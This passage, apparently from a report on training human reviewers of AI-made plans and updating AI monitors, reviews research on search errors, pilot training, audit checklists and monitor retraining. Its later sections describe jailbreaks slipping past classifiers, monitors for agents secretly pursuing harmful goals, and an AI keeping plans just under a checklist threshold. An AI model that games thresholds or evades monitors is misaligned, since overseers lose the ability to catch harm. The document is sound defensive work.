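In some settings, a second reviewer is a simpler alternative to planting known targets, or catch trials, among the cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding catch trials to a breast-screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. An organisation that can assign a second reviewer should therefore compare the two methods before it builds a system for planting harmful plans.

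To use this method, the hospital network would plant disguised harmful plans in the ordinary queue, much as Gordon and colleagues did with old mammograms, and immediately tell any reviewer who approved one what was wrong with it. The planted plans would also have to cover several types of harm. If every one shifted a burden onto the clinics, the T and O experiment suggests that reviewers would get better at noticing neglected clinics but perhaps not other harms.

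It is uncertain how well these findings apply to plans. Plan reviewers, like screeners, work through many harmless items and rarely find out what they missed. But a gun is visible somewhere in the image, while the harm in a plan may not be visible on any one page. *SEAM* (2026) pairs harmful tasks for computer-using AI agents with harmless versions. Two people judged both the whole tasks and the single pages, and neither would have carried out a harmful task as asked. But when they judged pages that appeared only in the harmful version, they saw a risk in the page alone in just 2 of 144 judgements. For pages that appeared only in the harmless version, they did so in 3 of 144. One page offered a card with a coin-cell battery in it, which is a danger only if the recipient is a small child, and the page didn't give the recipient's age. A reviewer who looks harder at every page could still miss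 a harm like this, because she has to connect two pages to see it.

### Learning the example instead of the category

A reviewer may also remember the supplier plan very well without being able to recognise another plan that does the same kind of harm.

McCarley, Kramer and colleagues gave volunteers five sessions of practice at finding knives in X-ray images of cluttered bags. The volunteers became faster and more accurate. The whole gain in sensitivity came from recognising a knife once they had looked at it, and their scanning did not become more effective. Part of that skill was specific to the knives they had practised on, and performance fell when unfamiliar ones appeared. According to the University of Illinois, where the researchers worked, there were 16 volunteers, and the improvement did not carry over when the knives changed size. The sample was small and made up of young adults,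 but a change in knife size is minor compared with moving from reviewing a supplier contract to reviewing a staff rota.

J. David Smith and colleagues made the task more abstract in *Visual search and the collapse of categorization* (2005). People learned to recognise categories of dot patterns, then looked for members of a category in displays of several patterns. Despite intensive training throughout the experiment, they did little better than guessing unless the display was extremely simple or the category extremely narrow. University at Buffalo's *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (2005) describes this work and a companion paper on "specific-token effects" in screening, which are effects tied to the particular items a person has seen. A hospital reviewer might likewise recognise burden-shifting in a one-page exercise but miss it in a sixty-page file,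 so a course needs to use whole files.

Later experiments had more encouraging results for categories. Yang and Zelinsky asked people to find teddy bears among random objects. Those given only the words "teddy bear" searched longer than those shown a picture of the exact bear, but they still looked at the bear far sooner than chance would predict, whether or not they had seen that bear before. In *Visual Foraging Promotes Perceptual Category Learning of Targets and Distractors*, practice at searching also improved people's classification of new items, although they did best with targets they had already seen. Teddy bears are familiar and look much alike, which may be why they are easier than dot patterns. Burden-shifting is new to most reviewers and looks different in every department, so it is probably more like the dot patterns.

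People who search for specific targets and general categories at the same time tend to miss more of the category targets. *How did I miss that?* tested 12 observers on this kind of search, which resembles a radiologist looking for suspected pneumonia while staying alert to anything else. When category targets were rarer, observers missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific targets. The gap disappeared only when category targets were four times as common as specific ones. Reviewers who are taught a few memorable cases and told to watch for similar harms may therefore do well on near-copies of those cases and poorly on other harms.

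### Practised emergencies and unexpected ones

Pilots have to use what they learned from one emergency in another that looks different, and the hospital wants its reviewers to do the same with plans. In some other respects, flying is less like plan review than luggage screening is, because a pilot has seconds to act, feels the aircraft respond and usually knows that something is wrong.

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, studied how well training prepares pilots for emergencies in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). Pilots in several well-publicised fatal crashes had not applied skills they had learned in training, and the team wanted to know whether such cases were rare exceptions (*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*, 2015). Pilots handled emergencies well when these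 were presented as they had practised them, but less well when they were presented differently. Pilots usually knew in advance what would go wrong in a training session, so they had little practice at working it out.

An experiment at Delft University of Technology, published in 2018, compared predictable training with varied, unpredictable training. Twenty airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Each practised for about half an hour, over the same number of runs. The ten pilots in the control group knew beforehand what would fail and repeated the same run several times. The other ten practised the different failures in mixed order, and the timing, the wind and often the side of the failure changed from run to run. Before each new pair of runs, they knew only that something would go wrong.

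All twenty pilots then flew a circuit at a different airport. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. To land safely, a pilot had to realise that the aircraft would be uncontrollable at the usual low landing speed, and work out a solution that nobody had taught. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. In the control group, two of the ten did, and four lost control in flight.

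The difference is large for such a small experiment. Assignment to groups was not fully random, because the researchers moved three pilots to balance the groups. But all three, two instructors and a pilot with more experience of light twin-engine aircraft, went to the control group, which if anything should have helped it. The test came straight after practice, so nobody knows how long the advantage lasts.

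The pilots with varied practice took longer to identify the failures during training, so a trainer who looked only at those sessions might have preferred the repetitive course. In a separate test with false airspeed readings, the two groups did about equally well. Varied practice had taught the pilots who received it how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, and they could apply this in a new situation, but it had not made them generally better at handling surprises. A hospital course on burden-shifting may likewise help reviewers catch burden-shifting in a new department without helping them catch a plan that leaks patient data.

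### Why aviation moved to evidence-based training

Regulators had a related problem with the emergencies that pilots practised. For decades, recurrent training consisted largely of fixed manoeuvres, many of them based on accidents involving the first generations of jet airliners. The assumption was that if a failure had caused a crash, pilots should practise it in the simulator until they could handle it. Engine failure on take-off is the standard example.

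Aircraft and their accidents changed, but most of the old exercises stayed on the list, and each new accident was a reason to add another. Pilots spent much of their limited simulator time on scripted exercises they already knew. Newer accidents also added to the pressure for change. In a review for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, Fletcher (2017) examined the effectiveness of pilot training after several accidents in which training had been cited as a contributing factor.

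The International Civil Aviation Organization set out a different approach in its *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (Doc 9995, 2013). An airline chooses training subjects using evidence of what currently goes wrong, drawn from accidents, ordinary flights and training results. It then uses varied scenarios to develop competencies that pilots need in many situations, such as noticing what is happening, solving problems and sharing the work. Nobody can rehearse every possible failure, so the scenarios are mostly a way to practise these competencies.

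The hospital's case library could easily turn into the old kind of list, with another compulsory exercise added after every audit. Under the aviation approach, the network would drop cases that no longer resemble current plans and choose new ones by mechanism. It should be careful not to define a "competency" too broadly, though. The Delft pilots improved on a principle they had practised but not on an unrelated problem, so a general course in "critical thinking about plans" may not help. Serious accidents are so rare that an airline can't easily show that its new programme prevents them, so the case for evidence-based training depends more on reasoning and simulator results than on crash statistics.

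### A training procedure for plan reviewers

These findings suggest how to build a course, although nobody has tested the whole procedure on people who review AI plans.

The trainers should start with misses that training could have prevented, using the results of blind re-review to find them. It also helps to know whether a reviewer would miss the same plan again. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) show searchers the same image twice to separate random misses, where the searcher is unlucky, from those where something about the image makes the target hard to find. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of harmful plans. If all the misses are random, they will miss only about 9% of the plans both times, but if they miss the same plans each time, the figure will be close to 30%. Plans are easier to remember than X-rays, so the network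 would have to use comparable reviewers for the second reading, or wait and disguise the file. Training should focus on the repeated misses, while shorter queues or a second reader are better remedies for random ones.

In the course, the reviewer gets the original file, approves or rejects the plan, and writes down her reason and how confident she is before the trainer shows her the outcome and the evidence that pointed to it. This order keeps hindsight out of her first reading and probably helps her remember the lesson. Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2008) found that people retained material better if they had first taken a test on it, and better still if they also got feedback. Feedback doubled the retention of answers that had been correct but hesitant, so a reviewer who rejected the supplier plan on a vague suspicion about the clinics needs the explanation too. Psychologists have also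 found that people are especially likely to correct errors they made with high confidence. This is encouraging, because the participants in the coding experiment were confident about their defective programs. Most of this research concerns recalling facts and general knowledge, which is easier than judging a plan.

The cases should then vary in everything except the mechanism, and each harmful plan needs a harmless look-alike. For the clinic shortages, a set might look like this:

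| Setting | Harmful plan | Harmless look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Staff rota | Cuts overtime at the large hospitals by moving night shifts to the clinics | Cuts overtime by removing a duplicate shift at every site |
| Patient transport | Shortens the average wait by collecting the most distant patients last | Shortens the average wait by adding a vehicle, with no change to the order of collection |
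| Computer support | Answers requests faster by no longer taking calls from small sites | Answers requests faster by hiring staff who serve all sites |

The two summaries in each pair describe the same improvement in the same words, and the difference between the plans is somewhere in the appendix. A reviewer who has learned the mechanism will check who is worse off because of the saving, and will approve the second plan.

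Trainers should mix burden-shifting plans with other harm types and with plans that have nothing wrong, as the Delft researchers did with their failures, and shouldn't announce which kind to expect. The reviewer then has to work out what is wrong with each plan, if anything. She will probably make more mistakes than in a session on burden-shifting alone, so her practice scores may make the course look worse than it is.

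Half the plans in a course might be harmful, but few of those in her daily queue will be. The prevalence effect is likely to return once she goes back to work, and her memory of the course may not prevent it. Planting a few harmful plans in her queue each month would keep her in practice and let the network track her miss rate. It is unclear how many the network should plant, because each one takes time away from real plans.

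Finally, the network has to test the reviewers on plans they have never seen. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* has a useful design for this. It tested 31 certified airport screeners on both threats they knew from training and novel ones. The hospital needs three kinds of harmful plan, with harmless look-alikes of each: close copies of the course cases, the same mechanisms in new departments, and mechanisms that the course left out. A high score on only the close copies would mean that reviewers remember the course cases, as McCarley's volunteers remembered the knives they had trained on.

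The comparison group should spend the same number of hours on the same misses, but read them as ordinary written summaries with the outcome at the top. Otherwise any difference between the groups might come from the extra time and attention. Each group needs to make about 80 independent judgements of harmful plans for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of harmful plans caught. The actual number will be higher, because judgements by the same reviewer or about the same plan are not independent. A single hospital network may not have enough reviewers, but several organisations could run the trial together. They should repeat the test with new plans after a few months, because a similar harm may not come up in reviewers' real work until then.

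## Do red-flag checklists help reviewers or narrow their attention?

The hospital network could write a checklist in an afternoon and attach it to every file, which is much less work than running a course. But people use "checklist" to mean two things, and they often defend one with evidence about the other.

A step list reminds people to do things they already know how to do, such as "confirm that every site has sent its stock figures", and somebody can write down all the steps in advance. A sign list names red flags, such as "the number of suppliers falls by more than half". No list can include every sign, and a reviewer who ticks an item correctly still has to decide what it means. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) note in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* that operating rooms use checklists widely, while the evidence on checklists for diagnosis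 is scarce and contradictory. The popularity of checklists in surgery is therefore a reason to use one for collecting the clinics' figures, but it gives little reason to expect that a list of red flags will catch the next harmful plan.

### Auditors and the signs of fraud

Financial auditing is a good place to look for evidence because audit firms routinely give staff lists of fraud signs, and researchers have tested such lists on practising auditors.

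Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* describes an experiment by Pincus (1989), who asked auditors to judge the risk of fraud in two cases, with or without a red-flags questionnaire. The questionnaire made no significant difference in the case without fraud, but in the case with fraud, auditors who used it rated the risk lower than those who didn't. Its users were therefore worse at telling the two cases apart, since a general relaxation should have lowered both ratings. Pincus speculated that they considered fewer relevant facts, or that the questionnaire led them to weigh good, neutral and bad signs evenly while the other auditors concentrated on the bad ones.

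Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case in which the US securities regulator had taken action over fraud. The auditors assessed the risk and then designed an audit programme, the set of procedures they would carry out. Those with a standard risk checklist rated the risk lower than those without one. Those given a standard audit programme designed procedures that were less effective at finding the fraud, measured against a benchmark that experts had validated. They were also no more inclined than the other auditors to consult a fraud specialist. The study did not include an honest company for comparison, so the checklist users might have rated any company lower. The standard programme result is probably more worrying for the hospital, because a fixed set of follow-up checks could lead every reviewer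 to telephone the same three large hospitals.

Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, think people have read too much into such results. They argue that some of the criticism applies to generic checklists whose users combine the answers in their heads, and that checklists could do better if they were tailored to the client and a formal model combined the answers.

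### A list against a plain instruction

Tailoring made little difference in the best experiment on code review. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of Java that handled website registration. The code had two security flaws. It wrote users' passwords and email addresses into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

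The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. One group just reviewed the code, and another was told to look for security problems. The other two got the same instruction plus a checklist. One group's checklist was general and had 22 items, while the other's was tailored and had seven items, all relevant to this code. Both checklists included items that pointed to the two flaws.

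| Group | Developers | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Security instruction | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and 22-item list | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and 7-item list | 41 | 46% | 68% |

One sentence of instruction made a large difference, and neither checklist added a detectable improvement. However, the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a gain of ten or even twenty percentage points. Everyone reviewed the same flawed code and the results cover only its two flaws, so they don't show how many false alarms the instruction caused.

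Several developers who missed the outdated method said they didn't know enough about it, and one had considered it during the review and judged it a good choice. A checklist item can direct someone to the right line of code, but it can't help much if they don't know what is wrong with that line. Other developers read the checklist only after finishing their review, or ignored it.

### Harms that are not on the list

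The medical experiment by Kämmer and colleagues comes closest to testing the main worry about training on past harms, because they deliberately left the right answer off a list of possible diagnoses for half the cases. Ninety medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. One group got the list, which had 17 diagnoses, and a warning that it might not include the answer.

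Students were right 49% of the time without a list, 75% with a list that contained the answer, and 43% with a list that didn't. The drop from 49% to 43% could be due to chance, but lists without the answer showed no sign of helping. Students with a list also took longer over each case and felt more confident, even when the answer was missing (68 on a scale from 10 to 100, compared with 59 without a list).

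Based on these figures, accuracy would be about 69% if a list contained the answer for 80% of patients. If it contained the answer for only 20%, accuracy would be 49%, the same as the students achieved with no list. A list of past harms could therefore work well for the hospital at first, but lose its value if it isn't updated as new plans do harm in other ways.

The design of a checklist can narrow reviewers' attention further. Seow (2011), in *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes*, compared two versions of a decision aid and found that the more restrictive one made users less able to identify problems it didn't mention. A form that requires reviewers to answer all twenty questions before continuing might have the same effect.

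### Reassurance and dilution

A reviewer who has answered "no" to twenty red flags may feel that her work has shown the plan to be safe. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) reports a similar effect among 55 auditors from a large Dutch practice. The auditors judged two accounting treatments that stretched the rules without clearly breaking them. Half of them first completed a checklist confirming that the company had disclosed the required items, which had no bearing on whether the accounting was sound. They rated the two treatments 6.22 and 5.78 for acceptability on an eleven-point scale, while the others rated both 4.21. The effect was stronger among auditors who had been told that the company's management, rather than an independent committee, had hired them. This was a step list, so even a list that does its own job properly can make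 people too comfortable about matters it doesn't cover.

When reviewers use a checklist, irrelevant facts can also weaken the effect of strong evidence. Wood had 140 senior auditors rate the likelihood of fraud at a textbook publisher from 0 to 9. About half filled in a list of red flags as they read. About half, some with the list and some without, received a file that also contained irrelevant facts, such as the publisher dropping one of its eleven holidays. These facts lowered the list users' ratings by 0.63 points on average and left the other auditors' ratings almost unchanged. Wood suggests that a list encourages people to compare the company with a typical fraud, feature by feature, and to treat anything that doesn't match as a sign of innocence.

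Wood's figures don't settle whether the list impaired auditors' judgement, although she concludes that it did. Auditors with the list rated the version of the case with more signs of fraud 1.42 points higher than the milder version when the file held only relevant facts, and 1.68 points higher when it also held irrelevant ones. For auditors without the list, the differences were only 0.46 and 1.23 points. The list users therefore distinguished the two versions at least as well, though each group had only 15 to 20 people and their advantage may be due to chance.

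Wood's experiment tested the effect of irrelevant facts in the file, not of weak items on the checklist. But weak items could also mislead a reviewer who counts ticks, because a plan with one alarming feature would score 1 out of 20 and look safer than a plan with three trivial ones. A single strong cue can work better. In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, auditors judged fraudulent companies less accurately than honest ones unless they first learned one specific sign of deception, negative emotion in the chief executive's words.

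Red-flag checklists can also fail on AI-made plans, because an AI that learns an item's threshold can propose plans that stay just below it.

### What lists do well

Checklists help in some settings. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* cites experiments in which clinicians made fewer errors in reading heart tracings and examining heart valves when they used a checklist to review their diagnosis. The relative benefit was similar at every level of expertise. Van Rinsum and colleagues cite an audit experiment in which people with a questionnaire on internal controls found more weaknesses than people without one. The overall record is mixed, though. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, covers four checklist studies, and in one of them a list of symptoms did no better than usual care.

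Timing may explain part of the difference. The clinicians used the list to check a decision, whereas Wood's auditors and the Berlin students had theirs from the start. This is a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways.

Lists also make reviews more consistent. A reviewer who once worked at a clinic may ask about clinics when her colleague may not, but a shared list means both have to answer the same questions. This matters most for new staff who don't yet have questions of their own.

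A completed checklist also leaves a record, so if the clinics run short, the auditors can see whether the reviewer considered them at all. This helps to distinguish evidence she overlooked from evidence she misjudged. *Auditors' memory for documented evidence* compared auditors who completed a prepared checklist with auditors who wrote their own notes. The checklist users finished faster and later recognised more of the items they had documented. But they spent less time reviewing the evidence, and the note-writers recorded a higher proportion of facts that pointed to fraud. The two groups' risk ratings did not differ.

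### One item at three levels

After the clinic shortages, the hospital's auditors want to add an item to the checklist. They could describe a surface feature, ask about the mechanism or ask a fully general question, much like their options for describing the miss in the case library. The table uses invented figures for the network's 1,000 plans, 100 of them harmful, and assumes each flagged plan takes 20 minutes to follow up.

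| Item | Harmful plans flagged (of 100) | Harmless plans flagged (of 900) | Follow-up time | Harmful share of unflagged plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier count falls by more than half | 5 | 10 | 5 hours | 9.6% |
| Who bears a cost that the summary does not count? | 30 | 90 | 40 hours | 8.0% |
| What would have to be true for this plan to harm someone we do not measure? | 60 | 360 | 140 hours | 6.9% |

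The supplier item would have caught the original plan, and anyone can apply it in seconds. It causes few false alarms because few plans change the suppliers. But it would miss a staff rota that moves night shifts to the clinics, and even a plan that cuts the suppliers by 48%.

A reviewer who asks about uncounted burdens will catch the rota, but nearly every plan burdens somebody, even if only with learning a new order form. She therefore needs a threshold, such as a burden that staff at the affected site would object to if they knew about it. Even then, she won't catch a plan that leaks patient data, because the leak doesn't move a burden from one site to another.

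The most general question could lead her to the leak. But an imaginative reviewer can answer it for any plan, so having an answer can't count as a red flag. She has to turn her answer into something she can check. For the supplier plan, her answer might be "the small clinics would have to hold less than two weeks' stock", which she could confirm or rule out with a few phone calls.

Very open prompts may not achieve much. Kämmer and colleagues told another group of students to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. Their accuracy was 53%, not detectably better than 49%. More specific prompts look more promising. In *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors identified more fraud risks when they had to link the red flags explicitly to what the company's managers were trying to achieve. The equivalent for a plan would be to ask how it could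 reach its savings target by leaving someone else worse off.

The last column of the table shows why a "no" shouldn't reassure anyone. A plan has a 10% chance of being harmful before the reviewer checks anything, and a 9.6% chance after a "no" on the supplier item. She learns very little from several such answers in a row, even though they look thorough.

### Writing, ordering and retiring items

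Some of the following rules rest on experiments, although none of the experiments involved AI-made plans.

When writing a list, the network should start with one plain sentence about what to look for, since that instruction accounted for most of the improvement in Braz and colleagues' experiment. It could also attach a short account of a real case. Bierstaker, Hanes Downey and colleagues (2022), in *Fraud Risk Assessment*, summarise two experiments with auditors and conclude that a one-page story of a fraud works better than a traditional checklist. The case for testing each item against the case library's harmless look-alikes rests on judgement, as does the case for tailoring the list to each type of plan. Boritz and Timoshenko recommend tailoring, but it brought no clear gain in code review.

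Their advice to combine the answers by formula is also sensible, though it rests on their reading of earlier research. Wood suggests much the same. A simple formula would weight each item by how much more often it applies to harmful plans than to harmless ones, so a strong flag would keep its weight however many weak ones appear with it. In the invented figures, the supplier item applies to 5% of harmful plans and 1.1% of harmless ones, so a "yes" multiplies the odds of harm by 4.5.

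The reviewer should read the file and write down her own concerns before she opens the list. This advice rests mostly on judgement, with some support from the studies of clinicians who checked their diagnoses after making them. The experiment on disclosure lists suggests that she should also record her verdict on the plan before anyone shows her a form full of completed steps. The Berlin students were warned that their list was incomplete and became more confident anyway, so printing that warning at the top is not enough.

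Rules for retiring items rest entirely on judgement. A checklist can grow as the pilots' compulsory exercises did, because nobody wants to be the one who removed an item. The network could set a maximum length, so that adding an item means dropping the one that is worst at separating harmful plans from harmless ones. The network will need several years of data to judge items that rarely flag a plan. If the supplier item flags 15 plans in a year and 5 prove harmful, the true share could be from about 12% to 62%.

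When a checklist item stops flagging plans, the harm may have disappeared, or plans may now do the same harm in a form that the item doesn't cover. Before retiring the supplier item, the auditors should check a random sample of recent plans for shortages at small sites, and see whether cuts of just under half have become more common. If the harm persists, they should rewrite the item to describe the mechanism that causes it. They can leave the supplier count to a monitor, which can check it on every plan without using the reviewer's attention.

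## How is an AI monitor retrained on audited failures?

Changing a monitor is in some ways easier than training a reviewer, because a monitor doesn't get tired and the new version checks every plan as soon as it is live. But a change that fixes one miss can cause others, or raise more false alarms than the staff can handle, so the network needs a careful procedure.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fullest public accounts of such a procedure. It describes six of the updates that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, made between April and June 2026 to its monitor, which screens requests to chatbots and the chatbots' answers. The figures are the company's own, and a chatbot request is much shorter than a hospital plan, but the steps would be similar.

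### Confirming the miss and finding its cause

The auditors first have to confirm that the plan was harmful, because training on a wrong label would teach the monitor to misjudge similar plans. At Sangfor, security staff spend about two hours confirming each failure and preparing examples of it. Ming and colleagues kept this step manual partly to make it harder for outsiders to corrupt the monitor with misleading traffic.

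Whoever checks the label should know more than the monitor did. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) used AI models to generate records of agents secretly pursuing harmful goals, and other AI models to filter out bad examples. They told the filter what the agent was secretly doing, because a filter with the same information as the monitor would probably have the same blind spots and throw away the cases the monitor most needed to learn from. The hospital's auditors have a similar advantage, since they can read about the outcome, but the monitor should train on the original file alone.

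The next step is to find out whether the monitor lacked information or misjudged what it had. If no document mentioned the clinics, retraining on the file would only teach the monitor to flag something else in it, such as the small number of suppliers. The network can test this by adding the clinics' stock figures to the file and running the old monitor again. If it now raises an alert, the network should change what goes into the file. If the file already included the delivery table and the monitor raises no alert even with the stock figures, it misjudged the information. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) makes a related distinction for monitors that read an agent's written reasoning, which can misunderstand what the agent is going to do, or understand it and still fail to recognise the problem. According to the paper, the second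 error probably dominates with current models.

Giving a monitor more information can sometimes fix its misses without retraining. Anthropic used to have one classifier for users' requests and another for its model's answers, and attackers got past them with answers that looked harmless unless read alongside the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both together. People trying to break the old system found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, compared with 2 in 226,000 for the new one. The new system's rate is about half the old one's, though two cases are too few to be sure how large the improvement is.

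Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had AI agents write programs for tasks such as playing video games and compiling reports, along with checks to detect when a program stopped working. In four of the five task areas, the checks written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex missed between 52% and 89% of the failures that followed a change in the environment, mostly because they didn't cover the records that would have revealed the failure. Adding checks on 32 more statistics removed most of the misses, even when the researchers chose the statistics at random. But monitoring everything also produces false alarms. A general monitor that learned what normal runs look like missed at most 18% of failures in three of the areas, but also raised alarms in 52% to 69% of the cases where something had changed and the program still worked.

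### Writing variants and harmless near-twins

A monitor that trains on a single miss may learn little beyond that one file, so developers have an AI model write many variants of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, gave an early demonstration with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. They took one observed example of each of several jailbreaking techniques, had a language model write about 1,000 imitations per technique, and trained a classifier on these and harmless requests. Afterwards, attacks of the same kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and altered versions less than 1/15 as often. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. The average success rate across both groups of attacks was 12% without them and about 1.3% with all of them.

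The models and attacks in that experiment are now out of date, but later systems still generate examples from observed failures. Peng and colleagues also warned, and it is still true, that responding quickly works best when each failure does little damage, because the first one harms someone before any response is possible.

Later work tried to automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) detects prompts unlike those in its training data and adapts to them with small updates, typically only two. In tests by Ming and colleagues, it never reacted to two new kinds of misinformation, because the text looked ordinary. The hospital's supplier plan also looked ordinary, which is a reason to keep auditing outcomes instead of relying on software to detect unusual plans.

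Sangfor's system writes about 4,000 examples for each new threat, half of them harmless. For a new category of harm, every harmless example closely resembles the harmful ones. For example, it pairs requests for help with gambling with requests for material that discourages it, so the monitor can't classify them by topic alone. The hospital could build its set from the pairs in the reviewers' course, changing the department, format and wording but keeping the shifted burden in only one plan of each pair. Someone who knows the clinics should read a sample, since the AI model might write a "harmless" plan that still leaves them short of resources. The hospital must not use the custodian's sealed cases in this work.

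To choose training examples, Sangfor's system runs the old monitor eight times on each candidate. It keeps every example on which the monitor errs or seems unsure, along with some of the easy ones. In the gambling update, leaving out the easy examples cut detection from 98.9% to 89.9% and raised false alarms from 1.5% to 8.8%.

### Choosing the kind of update

The network can change its monitor in five main ways. It can add an instruction to the monitor's prompt, or have software retrieve similar past cases and show them to the monitor alongside each new plan. It can fine-tune the monitor by training it further on new examples. It can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). Or it can write a fixed rule, such as an alert whenever the number of suppliers falls by more than half. The speed entries in this table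 are based partly on judgement.

| Update | Speed | Data needed | Reach | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | Minutes to write, longer to test | A few misses and their near-twins | Harms that staff can describe in words | Fixes one miss and causes another |
| Retrieved examples | Minutes per example | A labelled library | Plans that resemble a stored case | Longer prompts and little help with unfamiliar plans |
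| Fine-tuning | About a day once the system exists | Often thousands of examples | Reworded and altered versions of a harm | Weaker detection of older harms |
| Probe | Quick to train and run, slower to collect data for | Varied examples and access to the model's internals | Every plan, because it is so cheap | More errors on long or unfamiliar inputs |
| Fixed rule | Minutes | One miss | The exact pattern | Flags harmless matches and misses rewordings |

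Peng and colleagues compared several of these methods and found that fine-tuning worked best overall. Fixed text-matching rules did well against attacks like the observed ones, but their performance dropped more on altered versions than that of retrieved examples or fine-tuning.

A new instruction is the easiest change to try, and telling the monitor what its checks are for may be a good start. When Cao and colleagues told Codex that it would return to fix a program only because of its checks, the share of failures those checks missed fell from 69% to 6% in one game. Three weaker models still missed at least 84% with the same information. Adding examples of newly discovered misbehaviour to the prompt can also help. In *Hodoscope* (2026), this improved weaker monitors' ability to rank bad runs above good ones by up to 6.5 percentage points.

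Repeatedly editing a prompt soon stops helping. Storf and colleagues got most of their improvement by writing 15 different prompts and choosing the best. They then revised prompts in response to particular errors, but stopped after three rounds because fixing some failures had begun to cause others. *TextReg* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an edited prompt keeps working on new cases from the same source but gets worse on harder or slightly different ones. The hospital could miss this problem if it tests its new instruction only on purchasing plans.

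The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. In a pilot by Storf and colleagues, fine-tuning an open model on 2,000 examples was not detectably better than choosing the best prompt. Fine-tuning helped Peng and colleagues more, possibly because jailbreaks often have a recognisable style and secret sabotage may not. The pilot used only one model and one set of training choices, so it doesn't rule out larger gains.

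Fine-tuning can also make a monitor forget what it learned earlier. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes avoiding this by training a separate classifier for each new threat and leaving the existing classifiers unchanged. Sangfor instead starts each update from the same base model and trains it on the examples kept from every update so far.

Probes are attractive mainly because they cost so little to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a language model does, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and the hospital's files are long. A hospital that rents its model from another company also usually can't read the activations that probes need.

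On the day the audit of the clinic shortages ends, the network should probably add an instruction about sites that the summary leaves out and a fixed rule for the supplier count. Fine-tuning can wait until the network has found several misses that happened in the same way.

### An experiment with good and failed reports

In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a monitor can learn from other monitors' successes and failures. They gave AI models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. A monitor then read each model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and judged whether the model had misbehaved, for example by following the cue.

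Existing monitors raised far too many alerts. In one case, a model found an answer hidden in the question's metadata, rejected it and kept its own. The monitor still flagged the model for relying on the metadata.

To build training data, Yang and colleagues used two monitors, one that flagged too much and one that flagged too little. These produced 22,448 reports on a single model's reasoning, each with quoted evidence. The researchers selected 6,000 good reports for ordinary fine-tuning, in which a monitor learns to imitate correct examples. They also made 7,352 pairs, each a good and a failed report on the same reasoning, for preference training, in which a monitor learns to favour the good report. They held back 20% of the data for testing.

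Their score runs from 0 to 100, and both missed misbehaviour and false alarms lower it. The table shows the published scores averaged over four sets of questions.

| Monitor | All eight cues | Cue in a validation function | "Unauthorised access" cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.6 | 91.0 | 82.7 |
| Trained on good reports | 78.7 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| Trained on pairs | 83.4 | 94.7 | 68.6 |

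Yang and colleagues emphasise that the monitor trained on pairs got the best scores on six of the eight cues. But when scores were averaged over the question sets, it beat the untrained version on only four cues, and its overall average was slightly lower. Training on good reports alone made the monitor worse on seven cues.

Cues changed only about 20% to 27% of the answers, so even a monitor that never raised an alert would score between 84 and 89 by the paper's formula. Preference training may simply have made the monitor raise fewer alerts. That would fit its large loss on the "unauthorised access" cue, which misled the models most often, but we can't tell from the published scores, which combine misses and false alarms. The hospital should therefore report its monitor's miss rate and false alarm rate separately. Pairing good and failed reports is still sensible, since the case library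 will contain both, but this experiment gives only weak evidence that it works.

### Resetting the alert threshold

Like a course for reviewers, an update can make a monitor flag more plans without making it better at telling harmful plans from harmless ones. When harm is rare, following up the extra false alarms takes a lot of time. Suppose the network starts monitoring routine orders as well, and the monitor now checks 100,000 plans a year, of which 50 are harmful. An update raises the detection rate from 60% to 90% and the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 2%. As before, each alert takes 20 minutes to follow up.

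| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans flagged | 30 | 45 |
| Harmless plans flagged | About 500 | About 2,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Time to read all alerts | 177 hours | 681 hours |

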